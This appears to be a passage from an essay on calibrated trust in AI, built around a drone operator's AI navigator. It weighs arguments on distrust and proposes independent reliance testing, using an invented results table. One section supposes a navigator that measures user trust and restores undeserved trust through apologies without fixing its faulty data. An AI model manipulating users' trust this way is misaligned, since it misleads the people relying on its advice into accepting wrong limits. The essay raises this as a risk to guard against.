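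One objection is that healthy distrust will keep people from using AI that would benefit them, especially if it includes vague unease. Paaßen and colleagues reply that delaying adoption is often worth it, given past cases of discrimination, data theft and surveillance, because people need time to learn about a new use of AI and decide whether they want it. This argument fits an insurance score better than an altitude limit, because a society can debate the score for a year, but the camera operator has perhaps twenty seconds. Any debate about her navigator has to take place before the flight.

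Critics can also say that many people lack the knowledge to distrust well, or the power to act on their distrust. Paaßen and colleagues largely concede both points. They say distrust has to rest on something the person does trust, such as a doctor's own experience of making a diagnosis. People without technical knowledge can also base it on their experience of discrimination. Paaßen and colleagues think institutions and regulators have to act when workplace rules force people to follow a system they distrust, because individuals can't.

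### Raising trust that nobody has earned

An AI navigator that could measure the camera operator's trust might use that information to win back trust it doesn't deserve. It could do this without lying, by sending a warm apology after every wrong limit while still using the same outdated database.

There is some evidence that trust can be changed in this way. Webb and Hunt cite research by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which what people were told about a chatbot affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. Webb and Hunt recommend such "trust priming" before missions to give people an accurate picture of a robot, but a company could use it to give a flattering one. Paaßen and colleagues report that some critics already regard talk of trustworthy AI as a marketing ploy. A supplier that earns money each time someone uses its advice has a reason to want people to accept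 that advice more often, whether or not it is right.

The reply is that the same measurement can protect people. A system can't warn anyone about over-trust unless it can detect it, so banning such measures would also prevent useful warnings. This is a fair argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that suppliers will choose to provide the warnings, which is likely to depend on what they count as success.

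Suppose Beth is now wary, and accepts 60 per cent of the correct limits and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The supplier separately tries apologising to her and giving her a map that marks the hills where the navigator's data are poor.

| | Limits accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 40% | 37 minutes |
| After the apology | 90% | 90% | 10% | 39 minutes |
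| After the map | 80% | 20% | 5% | 15 minutes |

These invented results show how a poor measure of success could lead a supplier to choose the wrong change. A supplier that aimed to raise acceptance, or a trust score that rose with it, would choose the apology, which loses the team two minutes, while one that aimed to save the team time would choose the map. Buyers could therefore require tests of both reliance rates before and after any change meant to raise trust. The tests would need an independent record of which limits were wrong, because a supplier that decided this itself could make almost any change look good.
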